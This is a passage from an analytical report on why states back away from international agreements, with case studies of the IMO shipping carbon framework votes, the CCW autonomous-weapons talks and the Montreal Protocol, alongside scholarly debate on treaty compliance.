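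The October motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. In total, 127 delegations took part, up from 103 in April. Only the 108 parties to the air-pollution annex could have voted on the amendment itself, so at least 19 of the delegations that took part in October had no vote on adoption.

#### Which supporters moved

Published accounts identify eight April supporters that changed position. China, India, Kenya and Panama voted to adjourn, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained. Herbert Engineering, a ship-design firm, names a larger group that backed the adjournment or abstained, including the Bahamas, Liberia, Malaysia, Malta, New Zealand, the Philippines and Thailand. But its list covers countries that observers had considered supporters, and they may not all have voted yes in April. It is unclear whether Malta changed position, because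 Schuler says all 27 EU members backed the draft in April, but other accounts of the October split in the EU name only Greece and Cyprus.

There were more than eight. Only 49 states voted to continue, so at least 14 of the 63 April supporters did not. The real number is probably higher, because some Pacific states that abstained in April had since come out in favour of the framework.

The motion to adjourn needed 54 of the 106 votes cast. If China, India, Kenya and Panama had voted against it, the vote would have tied at 53 and the motion would have failed. These four countries therefore decided the adjournment by changing sides, but keeping their votes wouldn't have secured adoption. Herbert Engineering thought the opponents were close to a blocking third, and The Maritime Executive saw a strong possibility that the framework would have been defeated.

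The adjournment helped supporters who feared defeat because, according to the Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping's *Countdown reflecting on MEPC ES 2 and ISWG GHG 20*, governments would still be able to vote on the same draft a year later. It also let governments under pressure satisfy Washington without formally rejecting a climate measure. Brazil argued that delay was still a rejection, because the draft contained fixed dates that governments would have to renegotiate.

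### The sessions of 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. The committee met from 27 April to 1 May but did not vote on it. Researchers at University College London counted 59 countries willing to use the approved text as the basis for further work, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) puts support at 55 to 59. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports that 51 countries wanted to reopen the text to remove the charge or weaken the fuel targets.

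| Date | Question | For the framework | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Approve the draft | 63 | 16 | 24 |
| October 2025 | Adjourn for a year | 49 | 57 | 21 |
| May 2026 | Keep the draft as the basis for talks (no vote) | 59 | 51 | Not counted |

According to UCL, five countries that had voted to adjourn returned to the framework and ten that had abstained moved to support it, while only two moved the other way. But 59 of 110 is about 54%, well short of two thirds, and a government can support a text as a basis for talks without being ready to adopt it. A proposal led by Argentina had 24 supporters and one from Japan had seven.

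Both sides claimed success. The framework remained the central text, but the committee also agreed to consider alternatives. The U.S. State Department said its diplomats had opened a path to removing the charge (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*).

A working group resumed the talks on 1–4 September. Liberia wanted to link the rules to the availability and price of cleaner fuels. Japan proposed replacing the charge with contributions that shipowners would direct themselves, but most participants rejected this. A Chinese proposal that included reward payments reportedly drew broad support. Observers thought at least two thirds of states now favoured central pricing and collection, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). No vote tested that estimate, and it may have been optimistic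 because many details were still unsettled.

The group met again on 23–27 November, with nearly 1,400 registered participants, and failed to settle the main differences. The committee was due to meet from 30 November to 3 December, leaving 4 December free for the adjourned adoption session. But on 30 November Dominguez confirmed a new timetable that extended the committee's meeting through 4 December. PortNews (2026) concluded that this had effectively shelved the vote. This delay came from a schedule change, whereas the opponents had needed 54 votes to postpone adoption in October 2025.

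The meeting ended on 4 December 2026, and delegates postponed adoption until October 2027. They agreed on the outline of a new text, which would keep a limit on emissions per unit of energy and the idea of rewarding very clean fuels. They will also consider a cap on the cost of compliance. They have not settled what shipowners would pay or who would receive the money. According to Arab News, the likely alternative would start more slowly, use a different economic mechanism and guarantee less revenue for vulnerable countries.

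Working groups will meet from 31 March to 6 April 2027, before a committee session on 8 April, according to Libnanews' *Die IMO berichtet über die Entscheidung zu einem globalen Kohlenstoffpreis*. The new text would need approval in April and adoption in October to replace the original. The committee meets again on 11–14 October, and the adjourned session could resume on 15 October if it agrees. Under the proposed dates, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and the first compliance period would begin in January 2030, two years later than originally planned.

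Governments were still far apart on money. The United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme with liquefied natural gas (LNG) among the eligible fuels, and Saudi Arabia wanted shipowners to invest directly in projects that cut emissions. European and Pacific governments wanted to keep a mandatory charge. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country was prepared to go to the International Court of Justice.

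### Shipowners change their minds

The International Chamber of Shipping, whose members control more than 80% of the world's merchant fleet, supported adoption in 2025, mainly for the prospect of one global rule instead of many regional ones. But in the weeks before the October meeting, several large Greek and tanker companies broke with that position, and the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, called for a pause.

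Companies split partly according to the ships they had already bought. Owners who had invested heavily in LNG-powered ships sided with the opponents, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again*. Container lines had spent $150 billion on ships built to run on green fuels, and a charge on dirtier fuel would help them compete. Greece abstained after Greek owners changed their position, which suggests that they influenced its vote, though the American threats came in the same weeks.

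By May 2026 the International Chamber of Shipping was saying many governments could not adopt a global framework without further adjustments. In November the leading shipping associations asked for rules that were "practical, effective and fit-for-purpose" and took account of the cost of cleaner fuels. An industry source told AFP that shipping companies doubted the IMO could manage large sums of money (*Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*, The Straits Times). After the December delay the Chamber again said it was disappointed and that owners needed certainty before they could invest.

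### Was it pressure or honest reconsideration?

Opponents of the framework say that governments had good reasons to reconsider. BIMCO called the April support "less than impressive" because many states with strong views had abstained. The draft would require scarce, expensive fuels and create a fund unlike anything MARPOL normally contains. Governments were supposed to adopt the draft before finishing the guidelines on certifying fuels and sharing out the revenue. Several delegations gave the unfinished guidelines as their reason for supporting the delay or abstaining.

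Poorer countries had doubts too. Dominica's representative, Benoit Bardouille, supported decarbonising shipping but feared that higher freight costs would raise prices on islands that import most of what they consume. Papua New Guinea's delegate also wanted to know how the fund would share its money. Tristan Smith, a UCL professor who supported the framework, called such worries "very legitimate". His research group estimated that the framework could raise transport costs by around 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035.

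Supporters can reply that governments knew most of this in April. The fuels were already scarce, and the fund was already in the draft. The threats of retaliation came later, and the UCL researchers cited the changes of position as evidence that the threats had worked. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some delegates said "outside pressures" explained the adjournment better than concerns about the text. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because governments also had six months to study the costs and read the economic analyses that opponents submitted.

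A government's actions during the extra year are better evidence of its motive than its statements in October. A government with honest doubts should have proposed changes, while one that had only given way to threats had no reason to. China and Japan brought proposals in 2026, which suggests that they wanted different terms. Honest doubts do not easily explain why five countries returned to the unchanged text by May, since its flaws were still there. Those governments seem more likely to have wanted to avoid a confrontation in October. The United States tried to end the talks, so it wanted the delay in order to stop the framework rather than improve it.

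If four states had switched sides, the adjournment would have failed, so even modest pressure could have decided the vote. Pressure is less likely to explain why all 51 governments wanted to reopen the text in May, when no binding vote was imminent. Some of them may still have feared retaliation, because the United States was lobbying at that meeting too. Without the threats, the committee would probably have voted on adoption in October 2025, but the framework might still have fallen short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

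## Explanation five: some parties negotiate without intending to be bound

Governments sometimes join talks on a limit they do not want to accept, because negotiating can benefit them whether or not an agreement follows. On this view, a government that never intended to be bound withdraws when an agreement gets close, even without a special cause such as a threat or a lost vote at home.

Fred Iklé, who later directed the American arms control agency, gave the standard account in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). He used the term "side effects" for the benefits a government can get from talks without reaching an agreement. It can gain time if its rivals hold back during the talks. It can learn what other delegations fear from their proposals and questions. It can look cooperative, as American officials hoped to do when they discussed how a breakdown of the test-ban talks would appear to the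 public. It can divide its opponents with an offer that only some of them like. It can also head off a stronger process, because other bodies hesitate to take up a subject that one is already handling.

Sincere negotiators also benefit from many of the same side effects, so the side effects alone don't prove bad faith. An observer has to ask whether a government would still take part if the talks were likely to succeed.

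### Why accepting a principle can cost nothing

Suppose Avaria would lose 20 from a treaty against its deep-sea mining machines, through lost ore if it joined or lost trade if it stayed out. Endorsing the treaty's principles would earn it goodwill worth 1. If the endorsement made the treaty 10 percentage points more likely, Avaria's expected loss would be 2, more than the goodwill is worth, so it would refuse. But if Avaria is sure it can veto the treaty at the last stage, the endorsement doesn't make the treaty any more likely, so Avaria would endorse the principles for the goodwill.

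Governments that want the treaty will endorse the principles too, so the endorsements don't help anyone tell the two kinds of government apart. Requiring governments to give something up might help. Suppose they get the goodwill only if they host a trial inspection, which leaves them 2 worse off. A neighbour that would gain 10 from the treaty, and thinks the trial makes the treaty 30 percentage points more likely, expects 3 plus the goodwill in return, so it agrees. Avaria would lose 2 for goodwill worth 1, so it declines.

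The trial stops working if the side effects of the talks are valuable enough. If the talks also keep a stricter treaty off another body's agenda, and Avaria values that at 4, it will host the inspectors and still veto the treaty under negotiation.

A sincere government can therefore show its intentions by accepting some of the treaty's burdens early. It might pass domestic legislation before the treaty requires it, stop the activity for a fixed period, or accept trial inspections, as Britain did at commercial plants during the biological weapons talks. Refusing such steps is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a sincere government may fear that rivals will cheat or that its secrets will be exposed. It has fewer innocent reasons to refuse a law that takes effect only once rivals have passed the same one, because such a law avoids both dangers.

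### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols covers one kind of weapon or hazard, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus.

The parties began with informal meetings of experts, which they had agreed in 2013 to hold, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference in 2016 set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also agreed that peaceful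 uses of the technology should not be hampered. Because the principles created no new legal duties, opponents of a treaty could endorse them without giving anything up.

In 2021 the group was still considering every option from a treaty to no new measures. In November 2023 the parties gave it the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let supporters and opponents of a treaty accept the same mandate.

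The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The number of states that support using it as the basis for negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. The report describes what makes a weapon autonomous, requires human judgment and control to ensure compliance with humanitarian law, and lists measures to reduce risk. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the report. The final version dropped references to ethics and to the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and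 traceability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

#### What each government asked for next

The delegates stated their positions a few days later at a meeting to prepare for the November review conference. The table draws on an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

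| State | Stated position, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | No convincing case for new restrictions; states should choose their own forms of human control; the expert group should remain a forum for discussion |
| United States | Experts need several more years, partly to clarify how existing law applies |
| India | Further deliberation, with exchanges on national practice |
| Israel | Ready for further discussion; the report does not prejudge the nature of any outcome |
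| China | A mandate that all parties can accept |
| United Kingdom | A mandate with broad support that preserves the September consensus |
| France | Possibly a mandate to negotiate, but willing to seek one that everyone accepts |
| Singapore | A treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would hardly be effective |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico | A mandate to negotiate now |

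In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol. Under their plan, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons.

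#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected on the first day to observers, including the European Union, taking part, and this forced delegates to meet informally, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The United States wanted any negotiations to run for five years.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By Thursday evening, key parts of the proposal were in square brackets, marking them as disputed. On Friday night, treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol", first for an instrument that would presumably become one, then for an instrument with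 "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three neither phrase was in the text.

The parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the result a "watered-down mandate" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

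Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions that would allow negotiations of any kind. This resembles the domestic constraint in the third explanation, except that the supposed constraint came from the government that had sent him. A government can change its delegate's instructions by telephone during a week-long conference if it wants to.

### Did anyone renege?

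Russia and the United States blocked a binding mandate, but in this report's terms they did not renege, because neither had accepted one earlier. Russia was one of three states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, and it said in September 2026 that its position "remains unchanged". The United States did not vote against the 2024 resolution, but it had strongly opposed putting a treaty mandate in the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The theory of side effects may explain why both governments kept attending. Both openly opposed new binding rules, so other delegations had little reason to feel deceived.

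Russia's objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" is the closest thing to a reversal. In September, Russia had joined the consensus on a report that France and Spain read as combining prohibitions with regulations, though Cuba complained that the report failed to reflect that approach. Russia could also argue, without contradicting itself, that the report restated prohibitions already in humanitarian law, while the November wording invited new ones.

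The treaty's supporters retreated furthest from their own demands. Ireland had said in September that further conceptual discussions were "no longer appropriate", and Brazil had ruled out simply continuing the old mandate. Both then joined a consensus that does not require negotiations. They got more than a renewal, since the group must now work on an instrument rather than elements of one. Russia, which had asked in September only for a forum for discussion, also moved slightly.

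Other states moved towards negotiations over the previous year. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined the group that declared itself ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots. Reports differ on France and Germany. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists both among 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate in October. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of later Guardian coverage, lists them among the opponents of a binding law. Both reports could be partly right, because a government can want negotiations and still prefer a result that is only partly binding. France was promoting such a result during the conference.

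#### Were the opponents there for the side effects?

The evidence is strongest for Russia. It called the CCW the best possible forum, said taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and then used procedural objections to slow the forum down. A government trying to head off a stronger process would behave this way. According to Antena 3, which relays the Guardian's coverage, diplomats said Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

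The American record is consistent with both stalling and negotiating in good faith. Asking for five years gains time, but the United States also named particular questions that it wanted experts to settle, such as when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. It proposed that states exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons. That is a real offer, but it would require little of each state, since each would decide what to share. If American delegates use the next two years to settle the questions they named, that will be evidence of good faith.

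Fear of cheating could also explain some of the opposition, since a ban would be hard to check. Whether a drone needs a person's approval before it fires may depend on software that outsiders cannot see. But in September Russia said that autonomous weapons had big advantages and that states should decide for themselves how to control them, and it did not ask for better monitoring. A government with this view would probably refuse a limit even if inspection were perfect.

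Some supporters of a treaty may also not intend to be bound by it. As long as Russia is certain to block a treaty, a government that builds autonomous weapons can call for one without risking its own programme. The 76 states in favour of negotiations by September 2026 may therefore include some that would not ratify a strict protocol.

### What insincere talks can still produce

Talks can produce something useful even when some parties attend in bad faith. In September 2026 the parties agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, and the American delegate said such a description had "long eluded us". Officers, lawyers and engineers from rival states had spent years comparing how they understood human control. If governments later want a treaty, they won't have to start with definitions. The seven states had already built their proposal on the September report.

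Critics can answer that gaining this knowledge had serious drawbacks. Delegates reached consensus on the report partly by deleting the requirements that would have restricted weapon designers most, and armies kept developing the weapons in the meantime. But the deleted passages survive in earlier drafts, and negotiators in another forum could restore them.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The case for keeping the talks where they are depends on which states take part. Singapore's argument about the states most capable of building the weapons applies to any forum that those states could ignore. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because competing processes might deepen divisions. South Korea and India made similar points. On this view, a weak text that the military powers accept may restrain them more than a strong one they reject.

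Critics reply that a forum cannot restrain governments that use its rules to block limits. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations, and recommends negotiating through the General Assembly instead. Supporters of the nuclear test ban took their treaty to the General Assembly in 1996, although it is still not in force. Other states went outside the CCW to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, concluded in 2008, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. States also discuss military AI at summits, including one in 2026, but these summits cannot adopt a treaty.

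Article 8 of the convention offers an option between staying and leaving. A majority of the parties, currently 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) promoted this option before the November meeting. Russia could not stop such a conference from opening, but it might still block the result, because Article 8 requires states to adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus.

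By September 2026, 70 parties supported negotiations, five more than Article 8 requires to convene a conference. Requesting one would take more effort than issuing another joint statement and would mean confronting Russia and the United States, so it would show how many of the 70 are willing to accept that for the treaty they say they want.

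## The opposing view: most parties mean to comply, and help and clear rules matter more than threats

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments generally mean to keep their treaties and that few breaches come from a calculated decision to cheat. They reject the assumption, shared by several of the explanations so far, that a party will break a limit if it benefits from doing so. They conclude that clearer rules, practical help and open reporting do more good than punishment. Critics named this the managerial view.

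### Why governments usually keep their treaties

Nobody can measure how well states comply overall. Chayes and Chayes ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption is that states act in good faith, and they give three reasons for it.

A state can refuse to sign a treaty that doesn't suit it, and it has years to find out whether one does. Before the first ozone talks, the American position had to satisfy the departments of State, Commerce and Energy, the space agency, the environment agency, the budget office and several others. Compliance then becomes routine. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they follow the existing ones, and anyone who proposes a violation has to persuade the others. Governments also feel obliged to obey. If the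 Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with a limited countermove, but building one in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries.

Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to vague texts, lack of capacity and the time that change takes. The ABM Treaty, for example, required early-warning radars to be "along the periphery" of a country without saying how close to the border they had to be. Capacity matters most when a treaty is meant to change private behaviour. Any government can refrain from testing bombs in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide it must regulate power stations and cars, which takes scientists, inspectors and money. Even a capable government needs years to change an industry, so it may appear to be cheating if it is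 judged partway through.

Each cause has its own remedy: dispute settlement for vague texts, money and technical help for weak administrations, and transparency for governments that are slow to comply. When a government's conduct looks suspicious, other governments ask it to explain. As they address its excuses one by one, it has to choose between complying and openly defying the treaty, which even powerful states find uncomfortable.

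The radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, is an example of this process. The Soviet government first claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites. After years of argument, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute. But the United States had also tied progress on later arms agreements to the outcome, so the Soviet government was responding to pressure as well as persuasion.

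This theory is about treaties in force, and most of the reneging described so far happened before a treaty took force. But Chayes and Chayes also expect governments to resist strict rules that they doubt they can carry out, and to settle for looser ones. A government that withdraws before the binding vote may therefore be taking the promise seriously. If so, the others should offer it help, more time or an easier first step.

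### Easy promises and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but dispute the lesson drawn from this. They argue that most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway, so states have little to gain from breaking them. They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires its parties to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

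An invented example shows why depth matters. Avaria, the coastal state from the earlier examples, and one neighbour consider cutting their seabed mining. A cut of x% costs a state x²/100 per quarter in lost ore. The cleaner water is worth 0.2x to that state and x to the other, because currents carry most of the silt across the border. With no treaty, each state would cut by 10%, since cutting further would cost it more than the extra benefit at home. Under a treaty that requires more, a state that cheats returns to 10% while the other makes the full cut. When the other state discovers this, it returns to 10% too.

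With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, the restraint condition from the first explanation gives these results:

| Cut required | Quarterly payoff if both comply | Quarterly payoff from undiscovered cheating | Longest tolerable detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 11 | No limit |
| 20% | 20 | 21 | 21 quarters |
| 40% | 32 | 41 | 11 quarters |
| 60% | 36 | 61 | 6 quarters |

Suppose inspectors need three years to find a violation. The prospect of losing the deal is then enough to deter cheating on a 20% cut, but not on a 40% cut, even though both states would be better off with it. A fine of about 19, payable on discovery, would deter cheating on the 40% cut. The 60% cut would need a fine of about 385.

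If the two states know this and cannot agree on fines, they will sign the 20% treaty and keep it. A researcher who looked only at signed treaties would find perfect compliance and no penalties, and might conclude that penalties are unnecessary. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school-board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because school orchestras that cut them by 75% play no more wrong notes at concerts than other orchestras do. The orchestras that cut rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

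The example also shows how high compliance and frequent reneging can occur together. States that have endorsed a 40% cut in principle may realize, once they work out the inspections, that it won't be kept. They can then weaken the cut or withdraw, and neither is recorded as a breach.

Downs and colleagues reach the same result with a model in which two countries start from tariffs of 100%. To deter cheating on a 5% reduction, each must be ready to retaliate for two periods. Even endless retaliation cannot support a reduction deeper than about 37%.

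#### What the record shows

Arms control before the late 1980s fits their argument because it demanded little. The SALT II agreement of 1979, for example, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. In trade, enforcement became stronger as the rules demanded more. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, whose rules went much further, made authorisation automatic unless every member objected. But governments can also renege on enforcement. The United States later blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019.

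Some violations were also plainly deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more of its parties than most arms agreements, and they broke it more often. Downs and colleagues cite the Japanese cruiser *Atago*, which was 20% larger than Japan had announced, a discrepancy that neither vague wording nor lack of capacity explains.

The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The superpowers eliminated a whole class of missiles and later agreed to cut strategic warheads by 40%, with no formal penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have gone far beyond what would have happened anyway. They may be right, but an argument that reclassifies deep agreements as shallow after they succeed is hard to refute.

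Both sides cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but the results were modest because nobody could watch the ships. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was close to 100%. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the rule being easy for inspectors to check. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could detain any ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since detention works only if an inspector can see the violation.

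### Do treaties change behaviour or select the willing?

To decide between the two views, researchers need to know what a country would have done without the treaty. Political scientists have debated this question using data on one promise, Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for current transactions such as imports. It can't formally withdraw that promise, and the IMF neither rewards acceptance nor punishes refusal.

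Beth Simmons published the first estimate in 2000, using yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. After allowing for conditions such as economic growth and currency reserves, she found that countries bound by Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that the signatories were different to begin with. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years beforehand. Their behaviour in those years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries already bound.

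She therefore built a model with one equation for who signs and separate equations for how signatories and non-signatories behave. The model allows a government's hidden traits, such as its belief in open markets, to influence both whether it signs and how it behaves. Once the model accounted for these traits, signing reduced the chance that a country would reimpose restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after lifting them, and by almost nothing after that. On this reading, the treaty mainly screens out governments that don't expect to comply, because signing is burdensome enough to deter them.

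Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. They also found that one variable in the model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they removed the correction for hidden traits, the estimated effects rose only slightly, from about 10 to 14 points in one year and from 13 to 16 in the next. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

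Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, pairing countries that signed with similar countries that did not. They matched countries on their restrictions over the previous four years and on many other measures, and used some of these, such as openness to foreign capital, as proxies for political will. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, the matched signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than the non-signatories, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

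That interval is wide enough to include von Stein's 13 points, and matching cannot correct for a trait that nobody has measured. The most likely reading is that signing had some effect of its own, but its size and duration are uncertain. This modestly supports Chayes and Chayes, because the effect appeared without formal penalties. But the promise required little change from most countries by the time they made it, so the result is weak evidence about limits that require a large sacrifice.

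### The Montreal Protocol

Both sides most want to claim the Montreal Protocol as evidence for their view. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, which destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments began in 1985 with the Vienna Convention, which required only cooperation on research, information and policy. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut in CFC consumption from 1986 levels by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

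Chayes and Chayes recommend starting small and tightening later. Downs and colleagues reply that the Montreal Protocol's first step was shallow. They cite economists who concluded that the protocol required only reductions that polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. This criticism is fair for the 1987 text but weaker for the full phase-out, unless substitutes had by then made that cheap as well.

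#### DuPont changes its position

The substitutes depended heavily on DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. It then opposed regulation for a decade and cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit.

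Even then DuPont did not act on its promise. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request to stop production, saying that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

The timing suggests that the evidence mattered, which fits the managerial view that parties revise their interests as they learn. DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a worldwide limit. It feared that the United States would otherwise restrict only American firms, and a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes that few companies could make. Those who favor enforcement can fairly say that for thirteen years the promise alone did not stop production, and that DuPont acted after governments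 had agreed on a limit that would also bind its competitors.

#### Cuts that bind by vote

The parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the protocol's list through an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided that they include a majority of the poorer countries and a majority of the richer ones. The adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, without ratification or a right to opt out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

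The Montreal Protocol's adjustment mechanism removes the wait between agreeing to a stricter limit and being bound by it, a stage at which governments often renege. Under tacit acceptance, a party can still object to a shipping amendment, but a party that dislikes a Montreal adjustment can lawfully escape it only by leaving the protocol. Chayes and Chayes value such mechanisms because they let a treaty adapt without the delays of ratification. This one mainly supports their view, since it works through clear procedure. The parties have so far made adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large producer would react to losing a vote.

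#### Trade limits and the fund

The protocol required its parties to stop importing CFCs from states outside it, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. The restrictions also covered products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid them by showing that it met the same limits. A country that stayed out to profit from everyone else's restraint would therefore lose customers and supplies, and a factory would gain little by moving there.

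Here the argument for enforcement is stronger. The parties rarely had to use these measures, but the threat of them may have been enough. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs per person but expected to need many more refrigerators, and they wanted help paying for alternatives. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance in poorer countries. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

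Chayes and Chayes describe the protocol as the first treaty to promise significant aid of this kind, and the fund is the strongest evidence for their view. But besides supplying missing skills, the fund paid governments to accept a limit they had been free to refuse, and donors could withhold the money, so it changed incentives much as a penalty would.

#### What happens to a party that falls behind

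Four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully reported their CFC consumption. The parties appointed a group of experts, who found that most of the countries that had not reported were poor and lacked the knowledge and staff to do so. The parties responded with technical help, and reporting improved. This supports the managerial view almost without qualification.

The procedure for more serious failures to comply combines help with penalties. A party can report itself, or another party or the secretariat can raise the case. A committee of ten parties looks for a solution and makes recommendations to the full membership, which may offer aid, issue a caution or suspend the party's rights under the treaty, including trade rights.

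Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Its economy had shrunk drastically, so it was believable that Russia lacked the capacity to comply. The parties supported international aid but also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over its objections. Russia closed its CFC plants by the end of 2000, after donors paid for the closures. It received the aid and faced the restrictions at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

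#### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Air samples from Hawaii pointed to a source in eastern Asia.

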